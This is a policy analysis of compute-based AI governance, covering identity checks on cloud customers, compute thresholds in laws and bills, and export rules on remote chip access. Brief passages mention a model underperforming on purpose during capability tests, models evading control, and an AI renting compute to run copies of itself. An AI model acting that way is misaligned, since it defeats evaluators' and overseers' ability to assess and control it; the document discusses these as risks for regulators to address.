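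The most favourable evidence comes from *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho and Kim, 2012), which draws on about two million posts from a political forum on a leading web portal. In the 60 days after the rule began, the share of posts with swear words fell from 5.16% to 3.71%, a drop of more than a quarter. Over the same weeks a year earlier, the share had risen from 5.95% to 6.68%. On a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names, almost nothing changed. These comparisons suggest that the rule reduced swearing, although it is less clear among whom. In the totals, swearing fell most among the heaviest posters, but when Cho and Kim followed individuals, it was the occasional posters who swore less.

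However, the Korean regulator's own study found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9%, according to an article that Poynter (2012) quoted. *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015) examined 13,219 comments on 26 news sites before the April 2012 election, when some sites had already dropped the checks. Insults or swearing appeared in 18.1% of comments on sites that still verified identity and in 11.5% of comments on sites that did not.

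The checks did not necessarily make people ruder, because the sites chose whether to keep them and had different commenters. People who wrote ten or more comments produced 48% of comments on the sites with checks and 21% on the others. Cho and Kwon tried to adjust for this, but they knew little about each commenter beyond how much they wrote. They also found less abuse from people who logged in through a social media account, where other readers could see their profile. This may mean that being visible to other readers discourages abuse more than being identified to the website does.

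Honest users seem to have held back too, at least at first. *An empirical analysis of the real-name system* (Woo, Nah and Choi, 2010) found that people posted less and deleted more after the rule began. But it covered only ten days on either side of the change, and Cho and Kim found no lasting drop in participation.

In August 2012 the Constitutional Court of Korea, in *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5*, unanimously struck the rule down. The judges saw no evidence of a significant fall in defamatory posts. They noted that an abuser could use another person's name and number, that users were escaping to foreign websites, and that foreigners without a registration number could not post at all. In their view, the law treated all citizens as potential wrongdoers for the convenience of investigators. But in 2019 the court upheld identity checks on mobile phone customers, as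 CYRILLA's *Case on Identity Verification of Potential Subscribers to Mobile Communications Services* (2019) records.

The Korean case is probably close to the most favourable test of whether identity checks would deter AI misuse. People often write insults on impulse, and they have jobs and reputations to lose, whereas someone who spends weeks preparing a cyberattack has time to obtain someone else's identity. Just as Korean commenters could leave for foreign websites, AI users can rent from a foreign provider or download an open-weight model.

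### SIM cards

By July 2013 at least 80 countries required people to register prepaid SIM cards under their real names, or were considering it, according to GSMA's *The Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Card Users* (2013). Most wanted to fight crime and terrorism. GSMA, the trade body for mobile operators, found no evidence that registration had reduced crime. Its members pay for registration, so they have an interest in that conclusion. But *Missed connections*, a law journal article, also describes the evidence for registration as largely anecdotal.

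Mexico introduced phone registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later. Between 2009 and 2010, daily extortion calls rose by 40% and kidnappings by 8%. These figures don't prove that registration failed, because crime might have risen even faster without it. The Mexican senate's other reasons for the repeal are more convincing: it had been naive to expect criminals to register phones in their own names, thousands of shops could not verify what buyers told them, and the rule gave criminals a reason to steal registered phones.

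Britain considered mandatory SIM card registration after the London bombings of July 2005. A group of police, intelligence agencies and phone companies advised against it because it would bring no significant new benefit to investigations. In Australia, some criminals reportedly bought phone shops to supply themselves with untraceable cards. The harm to honest customers was more visible. Rwanda cut off more than 485,000 cards whose owners had missed the registration deadline.

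SIM cards and small rented servers are both cheap, easy to abandon and available from abroad, so identity checks on small cloud customers may well fail in the same ways as checks on phone users. The comparison applies poorly to large training runs, because a group that trains a model for months in one data centre can't change its identity every week the way a criminal can throw away a phone after one call.

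### What identity checks can still do

Identity checks can still deter casual abusers, people who would misuse a server or a model if it were easy but wouldn't buy a stolen passport to do it. The CyberWire's *NSTAC report offers guidance on combating abuse of domestic infrastructure* gives this as the idea behind the Commerce plan, and Cho and Kim's results lend it some support. Checking only high-risk customers would remove most of this benefit, because casual abusers need little compute and would rarely qualify as high-risk.

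Checks can also help investigators after an attack. Even a false identity may come with a working phone number, a payment and a log of connections. In the Korean phone case, prosecutors charged the person who had lent the documents. Such a trail can end with the lender, but the lender may be able to lead police further. For high-risk customers, a targeted check would keep this benefit and might improve it, since a provider with 1,000 customers to verify can check each one more thoroughly. For everyone else, investigators would have only the payment details and IP addresses that the provider keeps for its own purposes.

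The third benefit is linking accounts belonging to the same person. This would hamper hackers who keep switching servers, a habit that the Institute for Security and Technology's *Deterring the Abuse of US IaaS Providers* (2025) also describes. If every account requires an identity document, a banned customer needs a new identity for each new account. At the Korean price of $18 each, borrowed identities for 100 accounts would cost $1,800, which could ruin a petty spammer's business but would hardly deter a foreign intelligence service. Linking also works only within one provider unless companies compare their records.

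Checking only high-risk customers would lose most of this, which matters for targeted controls too. A customer can avoid a compute threshold by splitting a large job among many small accounts. A provider that doesn't know who owns those accounts needs another way to detect that they belong to the same customer.

Sanctions enforcement is the benefit of identity checks that would survive best if providers checked only customers who use a lot of compute. A provider has to know who its customers are to turn away a banned company, and a company training a leading model would need enough compute to cross any sensible threshold. It could still hide behind a shell company, a tactic that banks handled badly in the experiments, but a cloud provider with few customers to check could trace the owners of each one. Smaller customers are harder to exempt because US financial sanctions generally forbid dealings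 of any size, so providers would still have reason to compare their names with the sanctions lists.

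## How can high-risk AI training be defined precisely?

A cloud provider can limit its checks to high-risk training only if it can tell which training is high-risk. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal tried to define it for reports on foreign customers, which were to cover any "large AI model with potential capabilities" usable in malicious cyber activity. But this wording gave providers little help in deciding which models qualified.

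### A definition that fits almost any model

The Bureau of Industry and Security's definition had two conditions. A model needed the technical features of a "dual-use foundation model", a term from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, or other "technical parameters of concern". It also needed capabilities that could help with some part of a cyberattack. The bureau's examples included finding security holes, producing disinformation, and social engineering (tricking people into giving up passwords or access).

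The Center for Democracy & Technology objected that almost any generative model has such capabilities. A model that helps programmers find bugs also helps attackers find them, and Microsoft and OpenAI had already seen attackers using language models to work faster. Including disinformation and social engineering widened the definition further, to models that can't write code at all, because a model that can write a polite email from a bank can also write a fraudulent one. The Center could not tell what size or type of large model would fall outside the definition.

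Commerce planned to settle this later by publishing binding technical conditions, possibly including a compute threshold, and updating them as the technology changed. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024), noted that Commerce also wanted suggestions for red flags that would create a presumption that a customer was training such a model. A high compute threshold would have answered much of the Center's objection, but Commerce had still not published the conditions when comments closed in April 2024. Companies therefore had to comment without knowing whether the duty would cover a few customers or thousands.

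The vagueness mattered because providers would have had to act on incomplete knowledge. The draft counted awareness of a "high probability" as knowledge and gave a provider 15 days to report. In one of its examples, an American company that invests in a foreign one, partly with cloud credits, must report the deal if it has reason to believe the credits will pay for training a covered model. In another, training that starts outside the definition becomes covered when the provider learns more about what the model can do.

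President Biden's order had contained a numerical stopgap. Until Commerce set its conditions, a model would count if its training needed more than 10²⁶ operations and took place on a cluster in a single data centre with a peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, which required about 100,000 leading chips of the time. This definition was easy to understand, but a company could have avoided it by splitting its training between two sites.

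### Counting operations

A compute threshold replaces the question of what a model might do with a number that its developer can calculate. In symbols, the rule of thumb for training is:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Running the tokens forward through the model takes 2ND. The backward pass takes the other 4ND because it calculates how the error depends on both the parameters and the inputs of each layer.

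For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is below both of the main legal thresholds, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Without adding parameters, the developer would need about 24 trillion tokens to cross the first and about 238 trillion to cross the second. The next table applies the formula to four real models, using figures their developers published.

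| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 (DNA sequences) | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion active | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

The formula leaves out some computation, such as comparing the tokens in a long text with one another, and it covers only one run. It also needs adjustment for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Generating a token takes 2N operations, and training on it takes 6N. If the developer discards three of every four attempts, each token it keeps takes 14N operations, including those used to generate the discarded attempts. A rule therefore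 has to specify whether discarded attempts count.

Developers choose N and D before they start training, so they know roughly how much compute a run will use. This is a large part of Heim and Koessler's case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They recommend using compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and warn against treating it as a measure of risk in itself.

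Thresholds this high also do not affect ordinary users, such as students, who will not reach them by accident. If a chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $14 million, and one of 10²⁶ about $140 million.

### The thresholds in law

Most American laws and bills use 10²⁶, while the European Union uses 10²⁵. The figures for the FRONTIER Act come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Trahan has since revised the bill, so the figures may have changed.

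| Rule | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None for the reports developers had to make | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Regulators can add models below it | Duties began August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 |
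| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Revenue test similar to California's | Takes effect January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | 10²⁶ | Extra duties by revenue and AI spending | In Congress |

The European threshold is more flexible than the American ones. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra safety duties, but its developer can argue that it poses no unusual risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its number of users. In the United States, a model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP falls outside the definition, whatever it can do.

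The Commission's July 2025 guidelines added a much lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as a sign that a model is "general-purpose" and therefore has basic documentation duties. A run of that size would cost about $140,000 at the same prices, which a university laboratory could afford. To avoid covering too much, the classification also depends on what the model does, so a model that only transcribes speech doesn't count, even if its training took ten times the threshold.

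### Three proposals in Congress

In December 2026 Congress had three main proposals for regulating the most advanced AI: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the powers each would create but gives no compute threshold for any of them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) likewise refers to "frontier models" without defining them.

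The definition matters more in some of these proposals than in others because the consequences of meeting it differ. MONITOR would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow or how much of the inputs to AI development a company uses. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. If the definition wrongly included a harmless model, its developer would have some extra paperwork under FRONTIER but could face a product delay under MONITOR.

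The July version of FRONTIER has three tiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Anyone who trains or starts training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it before release and tell the government about serious safety incidents. A "large" developer must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A "very large" developer must have a licensed outside organisation continuously assess its safety work.

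Like California's law, FRONTIER counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold, along with the original training run. This stops a developer from training a model to just below the threshold and then continuing under another label. But it also raises the question of whether someone who fine-tunes another developer's model has trained a frontier model. If a student downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and fine-tunes it on a rented chip, the total is still above the threshold.

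California's answer is fairly clear, because it defines a frontier developer by the compute that the person has used or intends to use. Under the European guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. FRONTIER's wording is less clear. It probably covers only entities that have themselves used more than 10²⁶ operations, but its count includes the original training run. An explicit exemption would spare small users the need for a lawyer.

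### What falls below the thresholds

The main weakness of compute thresholds is that they can miss dangerous models. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Its predecessor, GLM-5, took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train by the formula, which is below both the European and American thresholds. GLM 5.3 is also below the European threshold unless later training added almost 50% more compute, and it would need nearly 15 times as much compute as GLM-5 to reach the American one.

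Better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute required to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁵ after about 27 months.

Developers with little compute may gain less from better methods than the eight-month figure suggests. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues retrained models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. The inventions they tested on small models explained less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, whereas Ho and colleagues' estimate implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Much of the rest came from changes that help more as models grow, above all the move to the transformer, the design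 behind today's language models.

Distillation is a quicker way to get under the threshold. It trains a smaller model on the output of a stronger one. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written with its R1 model, to fine-tune a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems on a hard mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model directly with reinforcement learning.

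If each example had 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would take 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP and cost about $1,100 at the prices above. Adding the compute the teacher model used to write the examples, which the EU counts as synthetic data generation, would barely change the total. Only adding the compute used to train the teacher, which the EU doesn't count, would raise the student's total substantially.

New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. DeepSeek's method would have cost a tiny fraction of that. A lower threshold would have covered it, but also many students and small companies that distil models for harmless purposes. Amendments agreed when the governor signed the act brought its definitions close to California's.

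Developers can also spend more compute after training, by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell et al., 2024) found that a small model given extra inference compute could outperform a model 14 times larger on problems the small one already sometimes solved. On the hardest problems, extra training helped more than extra inference. A training threshold doesn't count inference compute, even though two users of the same model can get quite different abilities from it depending on how much they spend.

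In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues from trends like these that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for fixed thresholds to work well. The evidence supports her on misuse, because people can do serious damage with models far below the thresholds. The evidence is weaker against Heim and Koessler's more modest claim. A developer exploring abilities that no earlier model had will usually need a lot of compute, and regulators may want to know about the training run before it ends.

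### Who is above them

A fixed compute threshold that at first covers a handful of developers would gradually cover many more. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed that level by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP (both 90% confidence intervals).

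It could also miss some of the most capable models. Anthropic says most of its 2026 Claude models would be outside the American definitions. The company would still count as a frontier developer once it started training one model above the threshold, but FRONTIER's duty to publish a report before release applies only to frontier models.

The compute threshold should fall over time if the aim is to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, because that ability takes less compute each year, but it should rise if the aim is to cover only the newest and largest models. Under the July version of FRONTIER, officials can raise the threshold but not lower it. They must also choose the level that best covers models with catastrophic risk and consider improvements in algorithms. Those improvements may well require a lower threshold, which officials would have no power to set.

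Other laws leave more room to revise the threshold, at least on paper. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also starts at 10²⁶ but would need a joint resolution of Congress for a new definition, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Passing a resolution could take longer than a generation of models lasts.

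Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves automatically, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They expected this to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But developers often keep the size of their largest runs secret. A small developer would need to know a competitor's figure to find out whether it had legal duties, so a regulator would have to collect the figures and publish the threshold.

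### Test the model, inspect the data or look at the company

Compute is an indirect sign of danger. Lawmakers could use other signs, but some appear only when it is too late to stop the training, and others are visible only to the developer.

| Trigger | Known before training? | Who can observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes, approximately | The developer, and to some extent its cloud provider |
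| Tested capability | No | Anyone with enough access to test the model |
| Hazardous training data | Yes, if the developer has chosen the data | The developer, or an auditor allowed to inspect the data |
| Developer's revenue or spending | Yes | The developer, its accountants and sometimes the public |

**Tested capabilities** come closest to what people worry about. Such a trigger might resemble FRONTIER's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given help with a weapon that is not publicly available, acted with no meaningful human oversight, for example by carrying out a cyberattack, or evaded control. This excludes much of what the 2024 proposal included. A model would not qualify merely because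 someone could misuse it to write fraudulent emails.

No test measures expected deaths, however. An evaluator can test whether a model answers questions about growing a virus or breaks into a practice network, but must then judge what a real attacker could do with the model's help. The test can miss an ability if the evaluator gives poor instructions or too little time, or if the model performs worse on purpose. It can also overstate the danger if a model does well on an exam but would be little use in a laboratory. Later fine-tuning can also change the result.

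Developers can predict how a model's average error will fall as they add compute, but they are much worse at predicting when a particular skill will appear. A cloud provider therefore can't use a capability trigger to decide which customers to check before training starts. Testing saved copies of the model during training would reveal new skills sooner, but someone must first decide which training runs to test.

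A definition that considers **hazardous data** can cover dangerous models trained with too little compute to reach a general threshold. Biden's order set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners trained on DNA from across the tree of life, used about 22 times the biological threshold but only about 2% of the general one. Its developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data to make the model less useful for designing them. Compute alone would not distinguish Evo 2 from a version trained with those viruses.

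*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, suggests that data matters independently of compute. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters and removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of some. The filtered models knew much less about that subject and did about as well as the unfiltered ones on other subjects. They also resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, but they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt.

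A developer could avoid a rule for models trained "mainly" on biological sequences by mixing the sequences with a larger amount of ordinary text. A limit on the absolute amount of hazardous data would be harder to evade, but it could cover large general models whose web training data includes such material. The low compute threshold also covers academic laboratories, most of which want to understand disease or design medicines. There may be no useful data trigger for hacking, because models learn how to fix programs and how programs break from the same code.

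**The size of the developer** is easy to establish from its accounts, and a size test spares small firms. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Congressman Jay Obernolte's office gave sparing small firms as a reason for linking the bill's duties to AI spending. But revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. California and New York apply their revenue tests only to "large" developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, added a revenue test for every frontier developer.

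The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* called the result the "Ilya loophole", because a laboratory with plenty of investment and no sales could train frontier models without owing anything. The name seems to refer to Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded a heavily funded laboratory with no product to sell.

The post credits FRONTIER with fixing this, since the bill's lowest tier has no revenue test, but the fix is only partial because the higher tiers still have one. A "large" developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A laboratory that spent $8 billion and sold nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a safety framework or pay for an audit. Requiring only one of the two conditions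 would move that laboratory into a higher tier, but would do the same to companies with large sales that had trained only one model above the threshold.

### Combining the triggers

The same choice between "and" and "or" arises whenever a law combines triggers. Requiring several conditions together spares more harmless developers but misses more dangerous models. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a Senate bill, covered models only if they used more than 10²⁶ operations and either could do many tasks or specialised in biology, chemistry, nuclear development or hacking. Evo 2, a biology model, would have been far too small to be covered. Biden's order handled this better by giving biological models their own, lower threshold.

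Triggers can also apply in sequence. A compute threshold could require a developer to notify regulators before a large training run, and tests of the finished model could then decide whether stricter duties follow. Each trigger would apply once the relevant information is available, and developers whose models pass the tests would avoid most of the burden. However, regulators would still have no reason to test a model that never crossed the threshold. To cover models such as GLM 5.3, they would need a power like the European Commission's to designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities. For an open-weight model, designation may come too late, since people can download copies before testing is finished.

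## How do checks limited to the largest compute customers work?

Only a few customers rent enough compute to train a leading AI model, so a government can require checks on them without checking anyone else. Egan and Heim proposed a detailed scheme for this in 2023. The US rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, also depends on the amount of compute, but it applies only to customers from certain countries.

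### Egan and Heim's scheme

The checks begin when a customer's compute use reaches a threshold. The provider estimates this use in FLOP by multiplying the chip-hours it already bills for by the chip's speed. Egan and Heim suggested starting the checks at about the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were leading models at the time. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, between today's European and American thresholds for training runs.

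Customers this large usually negotiate with a sales team, because they need thousands of chips and will pay tens of millions of dollars, so the provider can run the checks before signing a contract. If a customer's use grows gradually, the provider would keep a running total and set warnings, for example at 50% and 80% of the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a customer runs 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 40% of their top speed. The customer would reach the first warning after about 58 days, the second after 94 and the threshold after 117. If the checks weren't complete by then, the provider would cut off access.

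A running total needs a time limit, because otherwise smaller customers would eventually cross the threshold too. At the same speed, 500 H100s would take a little over three years to reach it. Egan and Heim note that developers experiment before the final training run, so the total for a whole project may be two to four times the compute of that run.

The checks resemble those a bank runs on a company. The provider collects the customer's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, founding documents, and a list of its directors and senior managers. For key staff and each beneficial owner, it also collects a date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number. The definition of a beneficial owner, including the 25% ownership test, matches the one in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal.

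The provider compares the customer's details with company registries and government lists. It also asks in general terms what the compute is for, and who else will use it if the customer plans to sublet it.

These checks are in some ways more intrusive for each person than the 2024 proposal, which left out national identification numbers. But the people checked run or own companies that can spend tens of millions of dollars on compute, and they will usually have given a bank the same information. Egan and Heim add that checking for a real legal entity could stop an AI system from renting compute on its own to run copies of itself.

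The provider keeps a record of each customer it accepts or refuses above the threshold, but reports only those who match a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Warning signs could include:

- a place on a US sanctions list or the Entity List
- strong links to a country of concern, for instance through owners, board members or large data transfers
- funding from an unclear source
- a request for far more compute than developers normally use for leading models

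The 2024 proposal would have required a report on every foreign customer who trained a covered model, with or without such signs.

Officials could order a provider to pause or end a customer's access, and could fine providers that deliberately skipped the checks. The checks alone would not ban anyone. Egan and Heim suggest barring Entity List companies, which would be a separate export control.

Providers would find it hard to verify a customer's stated purpose. Training a model and running one for millions of users (inference) both take a lot of compute, and some cloud services encrypt a customer's work so that the provider can't read it. Egan and Heim suggest looking at chip-hours and at how the customer wants the chips connected, since both tend to differ between training and inference.

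### Why renting is easier to control than selling

Egan and Heim's main worries about chip sales are that small purchases add up and that nobody can recall the chips. Neither applies to rentals. A company that buys 100 chips a month owns 1,200 after a year, while one that rents 100 still has the use of only 100 and can lose access at any time. A government could let a Chinese university rent a few chips and still refuse a Chinese company that wanted thousands. It could also change the threshold for rentals later, but it can't apply a new threshold to chips it has already let out of the country.

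For the same reason, they opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers. They expected a ban to cost American providers business and encourage China to build its own supply, and they thought small rentals posed little strategic risk.

However, cutting off a customer works only during training, because a customer who has finished can download the weights and leave. Customers could also move to providers in countries with no such checks, so Egan and Heim want other governments to adopt similar schemes. As a last resort, the United States could withhold chips from countries or companies that refused.

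### How many customers would it affect?

Egan and Heim expect the scheme to affect "only a small number of customers" at a few US providers, but give no percentage. In 2023, only a handful of models had used as much compute as their proposed threshold. Even if a provider with a million customers had 100 above the threshold, those 100 would be 0.01% of its customers.

They also expect few customers to be close to the threshold, because most use far less compute and a small group uses far more. As with the legal thresholds for training runs, more customers would exceed this threshold over time unless the government raised it.

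The share would be this small only if the government adopted the scheme by itself. Egan and Heim also suggest combining it with the identity checks that President Trump ordered in 2021, so that all IaaS customers face light checks and the largest face thorough ones. Small customers would still have to identify themselves, and the rules would have to define "light" strictly to spare them the costs of the 2024 proposal.

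Egan and Heim acknowledge that the scheme would miss some small models that already raise concerns about chemical weapons or hacking. They argue against lowering the threshold to include such models, because this would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful.

### The remote-access rule

For years, Chinese companies could rent American chips they could not buy, because the US government did not treat renting out computing power as an export. The Commerce Department's export-control office took this position in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

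The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows this gap by requiring a licence for some exports, re-exports and transfers of advanced chips. Suppliers need one if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide a "significant" amount of compute to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Compute is significant above 12 million aggregate total processing performance (TPP), a measure of the chips' combined speed.

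Officials review licence applications case by case. Chinese companies can sometimes buy chips directly on similar terms. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau.

The remote-access rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers. For example, a Norwegian company that lawfully imported 5,000 H100s for European customers would need a licence to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company a year later. Morrison Foerster notes that the licence requirement applies even if the chips' current holder had no part in the original sale. The rule still covers American chips when they are built into a foreign-made server.

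An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several linked data centres. Data centres are linked if they work as a unified whole, sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data. Sites that operate separately appear to count separately, which might let a customer divide a large job between them. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute used by Chinese and other covered customers from everyone else's.

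The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", software that chooses which products or videos to show people. The bureau says it exempted them because they don't pose the same threat to national security. But large internet companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba both run recommender systems and develop leading AI models. A customer could rent chips for recommendations and use some of them to train a language model. The exemption therefore depends on a stated purpose, which Egan and Heim consider hard to verify.

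Data centres that were already supplying significant compute to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". This gives operators a strong reason to comply if they need more American chips, but a weaker one if they plan to buy their next chips elsewhere.

### How much compute is 12 million TPP?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced TPP as a measure for chip exports. It combines the number of operations a chip can do each second with the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

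TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia rates the H100, in its fastest version, at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. This excludes a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the advertised speed. Its TPP is therefore:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Dividing 12 million by 15,800 gives about 760 chips. Fewer chips are needed to reach the threshold if they are newer. For example, Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 would be enough.

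Training software rarely keeps chips working at full speed. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would do about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second:

760 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷

The table shows how long they would take to complete training runs of different sizes.

| Training run | FLOP | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| EU's sign of a general-purpose model | 10²³ | 4 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
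| GLM-5 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 9 months |
| EU threshold for extra safety duties | 10²⁵ | 13 months |
| Main US threshold | 10²⁶ | 10.5 years |

These times assume 16-bit arithmetic. The H100 can do twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic with the same TPP, so a developer that used 8-bit numbers for most of the training could finish in little more than half the time.

The threshold is low enough to prevent a company from training the largest models on unlicensed chips at one site. But a Chinese company could stay just below it and still train a model the size of GLM-5 in under a year. GLM-5 is the predecessor of the model that built the Firefox attacks.

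TPP measures speed, whereas Egan and Heim's threshold measures total compute used. A company that rents 700 H100s for ten years could stay below the TPP threshold, while one that rents 800 for a month might cross it despite using less than 1% as much compute. A threshold based on speed is easier to apply at the point of sale, because the seller knows how fast the chips are but can't know how long a future customer will use them.

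### Does the rule apply inside the United States?

The rule almost certainly doesn't require a licence for an ordinary data centre in the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and "in-country" transfers, and US export law defines an in-country transfer as a change of user or use within a foreign country. A company that buys chips in California and installs them in Virginia does none of these things.

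The control applies only when chips are exported, re-exported or transferred, even though the bureau describes it as covering chips for data centres "wherever located". That phrase describes where the chips are going. The bureau's summary refers to "overseas data centers", and *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) likewise describes closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres abroad.

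An American cloud company's data centre in Ireland can fall under the rule, but its data centre in Virginia does not. However, if a Chinese customer uses both as a single system, officials might count the Virginia chips toward the threshold for the Irish site.

Congress may close this gap. The House voted by a wide margin in January 2026 for a bill called the Remote Access Security Act, as Li (2026) reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. The bill would let the Commerce Department directly control remote access to chips, including chips that never leave the United States.

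### Tracing the real owner

The remote-access rule requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the listed countries. As in the 2024 proposal, being aware of a high probability counts as knowledge, so a company can't protect itself by choosing not to ask.

The required checks are broader than the licence requirement. A German company with a Chinese investor holding 10% would have to disclose that stake when asked, but would not need a licence if its headquarters and ultimate parent were outside the listed countries. Egan and Heim's scheme would treat that investor as a beneficial owner only if they substantially controlled the company.

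Shell companies are the obvious way to evade both systems. A Chinese company could set up two firms in Dubai with hired directors and have each rent 700 H100s. Neither would cross the threshold, and the data centre might not discover that they had the same parent. A single front company could also rent far more than 700 if its owner stayed hidden.

Egan and Heim hoped that a new US requirement for companies to report their owners would help. The requirement took effect in January 2024, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Providers now have to rely more on what customers tell them, foreign registries and their own research.

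Renting 700 H100s at $2 an hour per chip would cost about $12 million a year. A provider should ask how a new firm with no products and few staff can pay this much, and Egan and Heim list unclear funding as a warning sign. They also suggest that government investigators do their own spot checks, which would be practical with so few customers to check.

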